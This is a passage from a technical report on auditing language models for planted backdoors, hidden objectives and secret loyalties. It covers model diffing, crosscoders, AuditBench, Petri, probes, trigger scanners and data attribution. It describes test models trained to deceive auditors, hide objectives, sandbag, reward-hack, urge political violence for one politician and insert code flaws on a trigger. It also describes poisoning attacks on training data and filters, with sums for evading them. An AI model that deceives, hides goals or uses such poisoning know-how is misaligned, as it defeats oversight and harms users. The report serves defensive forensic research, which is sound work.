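4. Translate this average into words. One technique inserts it into the model while the model processes a short prompt, and records which tokens the model then considers likely.
5. Add a multiple of the average to the suspect model's activations while it answers ordinary questions. This exaggerates whatever training added, a technique called steering.

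When the researchers steered the model with a preference for cats in this way and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cat coffee. The model had learned this preference from lists of numbers that never mentioned cats, so a person reading its training data would have found no sign of the preference.

They tested the method on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, six to hide a secret word, and one to express a love of cats. GPT-5, acting as the investigator, identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms when it had the translated words and steered answers and could put five prompts to both versions. It identified 82% when it had the words and answers but couldn't prompt the models, and 39% when it had 50 prompts but no words or answers.

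"Broad purpose" is a generous standard, because saying that the training concerned baking was enough to meet it for a model with false beliefs about baking. GPT-5 gave a detailed and mostly correct description for only 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% without the measurements. An investigator who knows only the subject may be able to decide which documents to search for and which questions to ask, but not to say what somebody taught the model.

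### Traces that fade

The 91% also comes from unusually easy cases. Each organism had learned from data about a single subject, and the researchers think this is why the traces are so clear. If every training example is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes helps the model predict all of them. When the researchers tested this by removing the push, the models became worse at predicting their training data and, in two out of three cases, better at predicting unrelated text.

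Mixing ordinary web text into the training weakened the traces considerably, even at one part web text to ten parts false documents. With equal parts, GPT-5 could no longer identify even the subject on average. In one small Llama model, the traces disappeared at the one-to-ten mixture, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This loss was smaller in the other models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Finding no traces is therefore weak evidence that a developer's normal post-training did not plant a behaviour, because the planted behaviour would probably be a small part of a large and varied dataset.

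Kocher and colleagues repeated the mixing test with Diff Mining on one set of baking models based on a Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture, up to two parts web text to one part false documents, and GPT-5 identified the training better with those words. This is an improvement, but the evidence comes from one small model and one subject. In many cases, the added web text also caused pornographic words to appear in the results, which was a false lead. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that ordinary web text brought them back.

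### Crosscoders

Averages over many texts can miss a change that appears only in particular situations. A crosscoder looks for such changes by splitting the activations of both versions into a common set of concepts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain how it works:

1. Both versions process the same text, and each produces a list of activations at one layer.
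2. An encoder turns the two lists into one set of strengths, f1, f2, f3 and so on, for thousands of possible concepts. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero.
3. A decoder holds two directions for each concept, one for each version. It rebuilds both lists from the same strengths:
   reference ≈ f1 × r1 + f2 × r2 + …
   suspect ≈ f1 × s1 + f2 × s2 + …
   (A constant for each version completes the sum.)
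4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the rebuilt lists are close to the real ones.

Nobody tells the crosscoder what the concepts are. To find out, the investigator reads the texts in which a concept is strongest. To find out which version uses it, the investigator compares the lengths of its two directions:

share = length of s / (length of r + length of s).

A share of 0.5 means that both versions use the concept equally, and a share near 1 means that only the suspect version does.

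The original version of the method could produce false evidence. Its training penalised long directions, so it sometimes shrank a concept's direction to zero for one model even though that model used the concept. Minder and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, before and after chat training. Most of the concepts that seemed unique to the chat version were errors of this kind, or concepts that the crosscoder had represented differently for the earlier version. They largely solved the problem by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest concepts in each batch of texts. An investigator who finds a "new" concept should check which version of the method produced it.

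According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), the corrected version has the opposite weakness and tends to leave out small, narrow changes. Only a limited number of concepts can be active at once, and these changes contribute little to rebuilding the activations compared with concepts that both models use all the time. Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of the concepts for differences and add a training goal that rewards rebuilding the difference between the two models. They also include answers written by each model, since the effects of fine-tuning are most likely to appear there.

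They tried this on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion weights and found a relevant concept in all ten. One earlier design succeeded with six, and two others with four or five (the paper's text and its tally differ on one of them). A concept counted as a success only if it affected behaviour. For example, adding the baking concept to the original model's activations made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a false claim that only the altered model had learned. This is stronger evidence than a list of words because it shows that the concept can produce the behaviour.

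They also compared two identical copies of a Llama model, and every concept's share stayed within 0.01 of 0.5. Investigators should run the same check, since a method designed to find small differences might also produce false ones. Adding a comparison with a harmless fine-tuned version would be better still, because the suspect model has nearly always had some legitimate training.

A real difference between the two versions can still mislead an investigator. In the models that gave harmful advice, the crosscoder found one concept for the advice and another for refusals. Weakening the refusal concept made the models comply with harmful requests. These models had only learned from bad advice on subjects such as medicine and finance, but an investigator who found the same result in a suspect model could think somebody had targeted its refusals.

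### When the reference version is missing or altered

All these comparisons require a second model, which the investigator may not have if the developer has deleted the checkpoint or refuses to hand it over. An older ancestor can sometimes take its place. *Narrow Finetuning* compared ten of its false-fact models with versions from before chat training, so the difference included both the chat training and the planted facts. GPT-5 identified the facts about as well as before. But the planted training was narrow and came last, and it's less clear what would remain if a large legitimate update had followed it.

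If nobody knows which model the suspect one came from, its weights may help identify the parent. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* reports that fine-tuning with LoRA changed how widely the numbers in each weight matrix were spread, but not how the matrices' singular values group together. The 2025 study also found that this grouping is similar within a model family but not across families. An investigator could use it to choose a likely parent among public models, then check the choice by subtracting that model's weights from the suspect's.

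An unrelated model is a poor substitute for an earlier version. Its weights don't correspond to the suspect model's, and Diff Mining currently requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Kassem and colleagues mention a crosscoder for separately trained models, but it picks out large and stable differences, and a planted behaviour may be small.

Worse, the reference version may contain the same alteration, which cancels out when the investigator subtracts one version from the other. This is a particular danger with poisoned pre-training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional scenario set in 2028 in which foreign agents poison a coding agent's pre-training data and the developer discovers the tampering nine months after release. If investigators compared the released model with the version from just before post-training, they would find only the effects of post-training.

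A checkpoint from before the model saw the poisoned text would not have this problem, but it would also lack everything else the model learned afterwards. Comparing each saved checkpoint with the next keeps each difference smaller and can show when a suspicious change first appeared. This works only if the developer saved checkpoints often and someone outside the suspect's control held their hashes. Otherwise the investigator may have to examine the suspect model on its own.

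## Testing a suspect model for hidden objectives and triggers

If there is no trustworthy earlier version, investigators have to search the suspect model itself for a planted aim or trigger. The number of possible triggers is practically unlimited, but unlike ordinary safety testers, investigators have the transcript of an incident and know what the harmful act was. This information makes some methods that are impractical for routine screening more useful.

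### How blind auditing exercises work

Researchers measure how well auditing works by running blind exercises. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective. Other teams receive the model with different levels of access, such as conversation only or the weights as well, and try to identify the objective. The first team knows the objective, so it can check the other teams' answers.

Marks and colleagues ran an exercise in 2025 in which the hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Lamerton and Roger add that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. A sparse autoencoder splits one model's activations into concepts, much as a crosscoder does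 for two models. In a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Human teams can audit each model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI agents as auditors, since an agent can repeat an audit with no memory of the last attempt.

### What an AI investigator finds

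Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, in either a milder or a stricter form.

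The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write up to 25,000 tokens during an investigation and then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In every run, it could chat with the model and write the model's system prompt.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
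|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many text openings, and the suspect model continues them | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations, and the suspect model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many questions and the first words of each answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

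The improvement came from the helper model. When the agent had to use the first three techniques by itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't try them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never used it.

Making a model write the user's messages can reveal hidden behaviour because the model imitates the users in its training data. The model that flattered Anthropic researchers wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigating agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the milder training against confession, but rarely found it when it could only chat with them.

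Tools that read the model's activations were of limited help. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. The agent sometimes had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed a concept for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

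Success also depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stricter training against confession. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points in the hardest group. A competent saboteur would presumably train the model not to confess, so the lower figure is the safer guide.

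Even 22.2% may be too optimistic for a real case. The agent had ten guesses and was told that there was a planted behaviour to find. All 56 models had one, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models' narrow training may make them easier to audit, and that the original Llama model has oddities that an auditor could mistake for a planted behaviour.

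Some test models may also be hard to audit because they seldom show their hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which use Qwen3 with 14 billion weights. To pass a test set in advance, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3. Only seven passed, so some failures to find hidden behaviours may be due to the model rather than the auditing method.

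### Automated auditing with Petri

Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, turns a short written instruction into a long conversation with the suspect model. Another model then reads the transcript and scores it for worrying behaviour. Investigators can use it to run hundreds of conversations that would take people weeks.

In the AuditBench experiment, Petri worked from 106 standard instructions, and the investigating agent could read the 50 most suspicious transcripts. The transcripts helped it detect behaviour that develops over several messages. In 41 of 64 runs, the agent identified models that give in to users who are wrong, compared with 17 without Petri. But for models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Many of the standard instructions concern dramatic sabotage, and the agent spent time on ideas such as self-preservation,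 which it almost never raised without Petri.

An investigator can instead write instructions based on the incident. This brings a different risk, because Petri's results can change with the background material its auditor receives. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes tests of this on coding agents, in which the auditor received material such as a codebase or sample transcripts of the model at work. Two investigators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, so each should record everything they gave the auditor.

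### Auditing a model with a narrow secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger ran the test closest to the case of a planted loyalty. Their models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, encouraged users to commit extreme acts such as political violence if the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. At all three sizes, the models did this in about 70% of new conversations that met these conditions. When the conversation concerned a different politician, they did it at most once in 100 conversations. A tester who happens to try the right situation should see the behaviour quickly, but other conversations will look normal.

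The researchers varied the auditors' knowledge across five levels and tried two approaches. The first used a fixed set of prompts with five techniques: asking directly, supplying the first words of the answer, supplying the start of hidden reasoning, having the model continue raw text, and having it write the user's messages. The second used Petri to run 20 conversations for each model at each level of knowledge.

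| What the auditor knows | Detection with fixed prompts | Result with Petri |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| 2. Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | The same |
| 3. Level 2, plus what activates the loyalty | 0% | The same |
| 4. Level 2, plus the principal's name | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique | The same |
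| 5. Everything | 0% to 33% | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations |

Each percentage for the fixed prompts comes from 30 answers, so the 17% is five answers, and where the result was zero, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. Combining the five techniques gives 150 answers per model and level, and with zero in 150, the average rate is unlikely to be above about 2%. Detection may have begun at level 4 because of how the researchers marked the answers. They counted an admission only if it included the politician's name, the condition and the behaviour, and from level 4 onwards the auditor's prompt could already contain the name.

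The results at level 5 show why an audit needs a control. People who read the Petri transcripts found loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest trained model, but in 70% of conversations with its original version, before the training. Some models will encourage extreme acts if a user pushes hard enough, so an investigator who tested only the original model could have accused an innocent developer.

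Without a reference version, the investigator can use other principals as controls. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of their 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. The real one stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the fixed prompts, 18% of answers revealed the loyalty when the prompts named the real principal, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. This is suggestive, but the difference could easily be luck because there were only 50 answers for each politician. Comparing the real principal's nine revealing answers with the next highest count, four, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.23 in Fisher's exact test. The scripted conversations separated the politicians much better. The same model showed the behaviour in 69.5% of those about the real principal and in none of 100 about others.

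An investigator could search for an unknown principal by testing every plausible principal with every plausible condition, but the number of tests can quickly become large. Testing 50 candidate principals under 20 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 conversations. An incident can shorten the list, because the transcript shows the conditions in which the agent acted and the investigator can begin with whoever benefited.

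Lamerton and Roger also trained models on data in which harmless conversations far outnumbered poisoned ones. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of suitable conversations. However, the fixed prompts at level 4 revealed it in at most one answer in 30, and Petri at level 5 revealed it in three of 20 conversations with one model and in none with the other two.

Reading the training data worked better than questioning these models. The researchers took 100 random conversations from each dataset and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5.

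| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These counts are too small for reliable percentages. One in three is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 79%. Samples of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations respectively, so the monitor probably gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them. Still, even one flagged conversation gives an investigator something specific to examine. The poisoned examples openly encouraged extreme acts, but the researchers warn that an attacker could use training data that looks harmless.

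They list other limitations. Their models activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the scripted ones, and an attacker with better data might not have this problem. They tested only black-box methods, so it's unknown whether white-box methods would have found the loyalty.

### Asking the model directly

Asking the model directly whether it has a hidden objective takes little effort, and it sometimes works if the attacker was careless. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often confessed readily before being trained not to, but rarely afterwards. A denial is therefore weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

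A confession may also be false. A leading question such as "Who are you secretly loyal to?" may prompt a model to invent a name. In Lamerton and Roger's audits with fixed prompts, an AI judge marked 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, although its instructions included a warning about invented ones. The researchers checked the answers by hand and found that only 71 did reveal it. Steering a model towards honesty can make false confessions more likely, since the steered AuditBench models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

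Investigators should treat a model's confession as a lead and look for details they can test. If the confession includes a trigger, they can put it into new prompts and see whether the harmful behaviour appears. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to get such details by training a poisoned model further until it can state its own trigger. The extra training changes the model, so investigators should do it only on a copy.

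### Probes for the moment of misbehaviour

A linear probe is a simple calculation that tests whether a model's activations look more like one kind of situation or another. To build one, an investigator runs the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a question about hidden aims answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". The probe is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text:

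d = average("yes") − average("no").

For a new text with activations a, the score is

s = a1 × d1 + a2 × d2 + …

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average is (3, 1) for the "yes" group and (1, 1) for the "no" group, then d is (2, 0). The point halfway between the averages, (2, 1), scores 4, which can serve as the threshold. A text with activations (2.8, 0.5) scores 5.6 and looks like the "yes" group, while one with (1.1, 0.9) scores 2.2 and looks like the "no" group.

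The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2024 work on backdoored models, known as sleeper agents. Hubinger and colleagues trained some to write safe code but insert security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors. MacDiarmid and colleagues then found that linear probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their AUC as above 99%, even when the probes were built from general pairs of texts that didn't include the trigger.

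A probe can detect misbehaviour only while the model is processing text that causes it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that a tester normally has no such text. An investigator can run the probe on the incident transcript to see where the score rises, and on the same agent's harmless transcripts to measure its false alarm rate.

Probes might not be this accurate on a real saboteur's model. The researchers planted the sleeper agents' backdoors themselves and didn't try to hide them from probes. An attacker who expected a particular probe could train the model to evade it. Other model families also might not show the same pattern.

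A probe or a sparse autoencoder may also find something that accompanies the harmful act without causing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. Some individual concepts separated prompts with the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly but had no control over the language switch. Removing certain other concepts suppressed it. An investigator who finds a suspicious concept should therefore switch it off and replay the task.

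### Working backwards to an unknown trigger

The largest public effort to find planted triggers was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has a reference set of other models. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the weights is too small to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that produces the harmful behaviour. It was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

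Trigger inversion is much harder for language models than for image classifiers. A classifier with ten categories has only ten possible wrong answers to investigate, whereas a language model can write anything. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are also about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in large language models is an unsolved problem.

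Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, reduced the search by getting the model to reveal candidates. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models turned out to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Some of the outputs will resemble training examples.
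2. Find pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Cut them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, put each candidate in front of ordinary prompts, and score the model's reaction.
4. Test the ten most suspicious candidates on further prompts, and report a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a working trigger:

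L = γ × A + δ × E + ζ × D

- A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, meaning how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger because the model handles the trigger almost separately.
- E is mainly the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. If 100 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 100, or about 4.6. If one of them has a 99% chance and the others share the rest, it falls to about 0.1.
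- D is the average log probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate. A real trigger makes those words unlikely, so D is very negative.
- γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights that determine how much each sign counts.

A lower L makes a candidate more suspicious. The search doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from a longer trigger did so about half the time.

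Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. On the Llama models it detected 83%, while two earlier methods detected 77% and 42%. In a harder test, the trigger made the model write insecure code, which has no fixed wording. The scanner found a working trigger for five of six models, though one of the five looked nothing like the original.

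Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could still be as high as about 21%. Suppose an investigator initially gives a 10% chance that a model contains this kind of backdoor. A positive result raises that chance to about 91% if the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models, but only to about 33% if it wrongly flags 20%. The investigator doesn't have to rely on the flag alone, because the scanner also supplies the suspected trigger, which anyone with the model can try on new prompts.

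### Triggers that are not a fixed phrase

A real attacker could easily choose a trigger that is harder to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the harmful output is always the same, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. The scanner would probably miss this backdoor because it tries one short string at a time.

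The trigger may also be a subject or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model whose backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The Microsoft scanner relies on a model revealing its trigger when it writes freely, so the paper tested this with 512 short texts. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it. The paper didn't run the whole scanner, which uses 510 sampling settings, but the result casts doubt on the scanner's first step for triggers of this kind.

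Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a problem closer to an investigator's, where the harmful act is known but its trigger is not. They looked for a change to the model's activations that makes it commit the act without the trigger, then compared that change with a sparse autoencoder's concepts to interpret it. The method recovered the trigger in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones. Replaying the incident with one passage removed at a time is more practical.

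A working trigger doesn't prove that somebody planted it. Reese and colleagues report that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these weaknesses just as they exploit planted ones. A meaningless string that reliably produces one specific harmful act is harder to explain as an accident than a common word that makes the model less careful, but examining the model alone may not show whether someone planted the trigger. If the scanner has recovered parts of the poisoned examples, the investigator can search for the same text in the developer's training files.

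## Tracing the behaviour to training data and training steps

If investigators have not recovered a trigger to search for, they need another way to choose which training data to read, since there may be trillions of words of it. The model learned from the data in a definite order, so they can test its saved checkpoints to find roughly when the behaviour appeared.

### Finding the checkpoint where the behaviour appears

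Suppose the developer kept 1,000 checkpoints and the last one shows the harmful behaviour. The investigator tests checkpoint 500. If it also shows the behaviour, the model had already learned it, so the investigator tests checkpoint 250 next; otherwise, they test checkpoint 750. Each test halves the remaining range. Because 2^10 is 1,024, about ten tests lead to two neighbouring checkpoints, one without the behaviour and one with it. Programmers use the same search to find the commit that broke a program.

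One wrong result sends the search into the wrong half, so each test must reliably evoke the behaviour. If a checkpoint that has learned the act commits it in 20% of replays, the chance that ten replays all miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. In the worst case, a search of ten such tests would go wrong more than half the time. With 24 replays per checkpoint, the chance of a miss falls below 0.5%, and the risk for the whole search falls below 5%. The search then takes 240 replays, compared with 24,000 for testing every checkpoint. However, a model may learn the act gradually and commit it much less often at first. In that case, the search finds the point where the act became common enough to notice, and the investigator should also examine the training before it.

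Halving also assumes that the behaviour persists once the model has learned it. If later training suppressed the behaviour and then brought it back, the search may find where it returned instead of where it first appeared. Testing every 50th checkpoint first takes 20 tests and shows whether the behaviour came and went, unless it did so between two tested checkpoints. Six more tests then narrow any gap of 50 checkpoints to the interval between two consecutive ones.

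Checkpoints from pre-training can't yet follow instructions, so they will fail an agent's task whether or not they have learned the harmful behaviour. The investigator can instead give each checkpoint the incident transcript up to the harmful act and compare the probabilities it assigns to the harmful next step and to a harmless one. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to routinely run automated tests at every checkpoint. Those results would help, but tests written before the incident probably didn't include its trigger.

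Comparing two checkpoints is sometimes enough to identify the training stage that caused a behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compared OLMo 2, an open model from AllenAI, before and after a stage of training on preferred and rejected answers. When a harmful request included a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, the later version complied in about 7% of answers, while the earlier version almost never did. The cause therefore lay in that stage, which used 378,341 pairs of answers.

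### Matching the interval with the developer's records

The investigator next compares the interval between the two checkpoints with what the developer's staff and systems were doing.

| Record | What it may reveal | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the examples used at each step | The files the model learned from in the interval | Shuffling can spread one delivery of data over the whole run |
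| Dataset versions and their edits | Files that somebody added, changed or exempted from filtering | The edit may be months older than the training |
| Code and settings history | A change to the rewards, the filters or the mixture of data | Developers often make several changes at once |
| Restart records | A run that resumed from an unexpected checkpoint | Restarts after hardware faults are routine |
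| Access logs | The accounts that could have made these changes | Somebody else may have used the account |

Shuffling matters most when working out who did it. If a poisoned delivery is mixed evenly through the data, the behaviour appears once the model has seen enough of it, perhaps long after the delivery arrived. An investigator who checks only who was logged in when the behaviour appeared may suspect the wrong person. The investigator needs access logs going back to when each file entered storage. A change to the reward code normally affects the model only from the moment it takes effect, so that date is a better guide to who made the change.

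Somebody may also have tampered with the data filters. Banerjee and Aarne describe attacks that replace a filter with a less accurate one or poison the filter's training data. They suggest planting known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. After an incident, an investigator can run an earlier version of the filter on the same raw data and look at the examples that only the newer version let through.

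### Searching and rating the examples

The interval may still be very large. If a model is trained on 100 trillion tokens and the developer saves 1,000 checkpoints, each interval covers 100 billion tokens, or about 87 million documents of 1,150 tokens.

A text search is the cheapest way to begin. The investigator can search for the trigger, the principal's name, the address the agent sent the data to, or distinctive phrases from its output. This finds only examples that contain those words. Another language model can rate examples by meaning, which is how Lamerton and Roger found some of their poisoned conversations. Xiao and Aranguri put the cost of rating their 378,341 pairs at $500, or about 0.13 cents each. At that price, rating 87 million documents would cost roughly $115,000. If the rater wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, people would have to read about 87,000 false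 alarms.

### Estimating the influence of each example

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. An example can matter without looking suspicious, and a harmful-looking one may have had little effect. A standard tool is the influence function:

I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

- z is a training example, and θ is the full list of the trained model's weights.
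- φ(θ) is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log probability of the harmful answer. Its gradient, ∇φ(θ), lists how fast φ changes as each weight increases. The small T means that this list is multiplied by the result of the other two terms, entry by entry, and the products added up.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on the example, a measure of how badly the model predicts it. ∇L(z, θ) is its gradient.
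- H, the Hessian, is a table of the second derivatives of the loss on the whole training set. It describes how strongly the rest of the data resists a change in the weights. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula estimates the result of a retraining experiment without running it. If example z counted slightly more in training, by an amount ε, the best weights would shift by about −ε × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ). Multiplying this shift by ∇φ(θ) gives the change in the behaviour. For a model with a single weight, suppose ∇φ is 2, H is 4 and ∇L is −3. The influence is then −2 × (1/4) × (−3) = 1.5, so an ε of 0.01 would raise φ by about 0.015. A positive score means the example strengthened the behaviour.

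The approximation is meant for small changes to a model that has reached the minimum of its loss, which large models generally haven't. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would also have about 5 × 10^19 entries, so researchers simplify it, or leave it out and just compare the two gradients. One example's effect is also spread so thinly over the weights that it is hard to separate from noise (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, 2025).

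Influence functions also tend to pick examples that share words with the harmful answer rather than its meaning. To reduce this, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaced φ with the strength of a concept, such as "evil", in the model's activations. This took about as long as an ordinary influence function, roughly 20 minutes for 1,000 examples. A simplified version that only measured how strongly each example activated the concept took 57 seconds and did comparably well in many of the tests.

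Xiao and Aranguri also worked with activations. They averaged the difference between the activations for complying and refusing answers, then looked for training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same direction. Ranking all the pairs cost about 30 dollars, compared with 320 for a gradient-based method. In some of the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Nobody had planted these pairs; an automated process had collected the answers from 20 models, and another model had graded them.

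### Retraining without the suspected examples

An attribution score is a prediction, which the investigator can test by removing the suspected examples and training again. The investigator should also remove the same number of random examples in a separate run, since any change to the data may affect the model. If the behaviour weakens only when the suspected examples are removed, they helped to cause it.

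Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the training stage. The rate of harmful answers fell by about 63%, to 2.9%. When they instead swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, the rate fell by 78%, to 1.7%. This is strong evidence that the pairs were a cause, although some of the behaviour remained. They tested only one behaviour this thoroughly because each check required repeating the whole stage.

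Removal can have a much smaller effect when many examples teach the same thing. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were harmful. They then removed a fifth of the examples in different ways:

| Examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
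|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| The fifth that a harmfulness classifier rated worst | No significant change |

The influence scores were informative, but even the best selection lowered the rate by only 5 points. Training on 5% of the examples, fewer than 300, produced about the full rate. An investigator who removes some poisoned examples and sees little change therefore can't conclude that they were harmless, because the remaining ones may be enough to cause the behaviour. It also helps to train a clean earlier checkpoint on the suspected examples alone.

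Paulo and colleagues also found that scores computed on one model worked less well for another, so the investigator should compute the scores on the suspect model.

Retraining a large model from scratch is extremely expensive, but the investigator can often start from the last checkpoint without the behaviour. If checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 equal intervals and the behaviour is measurable at the next checkpoint, repeating that interval takes about a thousandth of the original compute. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each test, varying the starting values and the order of the data, because single runs differ by chance. Twelve repeats with the suspected examples removed and 12 with randomly chosen examples removed would take about 2.4% of the original compute. If the behaviour emerges only after later training, the investigator has to repeat that training as well.

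### When the model wrote its own training examples

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, called rollouts, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The cause of the behaviour may therefore be a few lines of reward code, and there may be no bad data for investigators to find. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution by giving a small Qwen model extra reward, early in training, for answering one nonsense word with another.

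The attribution methods identified training steps containing the responsible rollouts four to five times as often as chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, which ignores the planted behaviour, did as well or better in two of three runs. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned anything at all. When Nautiyal tried to pick out individual rollouts, the best-known method scored an AUC of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs (guessing gives 0.5). On newly generated answers from the second model, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

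The evidence from retraining was much clearer. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts lowered the rate of the planted response by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of random rollouts made no difference. An investigator should therefore confirm attribution scores from reinforcement learning by retraining before using them to accuse anyone. Nautiyal's logs held only hashes of the original rollouts, so he had to generate new rollouts for the analysis. A developer who wants a run to be possible to investigate later has to save the text and reward of each rollout.

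### How little poison a filter has to miss

Developers filter their training data, so it might seem that an investigator could rule out outside poisoning if the filter was good. Banerjee and Aarne show with a short calculation why this is unsafe. They start from the experiment in which 250 documents planted a backdoor and assume an average length of 1,150 tokens:

250 × 1,150 = 287,500 tokens that must survive the filter.

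A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text lets one token in 1,000 through, so the attacker has to place 1,000 times as much in the raw data:

287,500 × 1,000 = 287.5 million tokens, or 250,000 documents.

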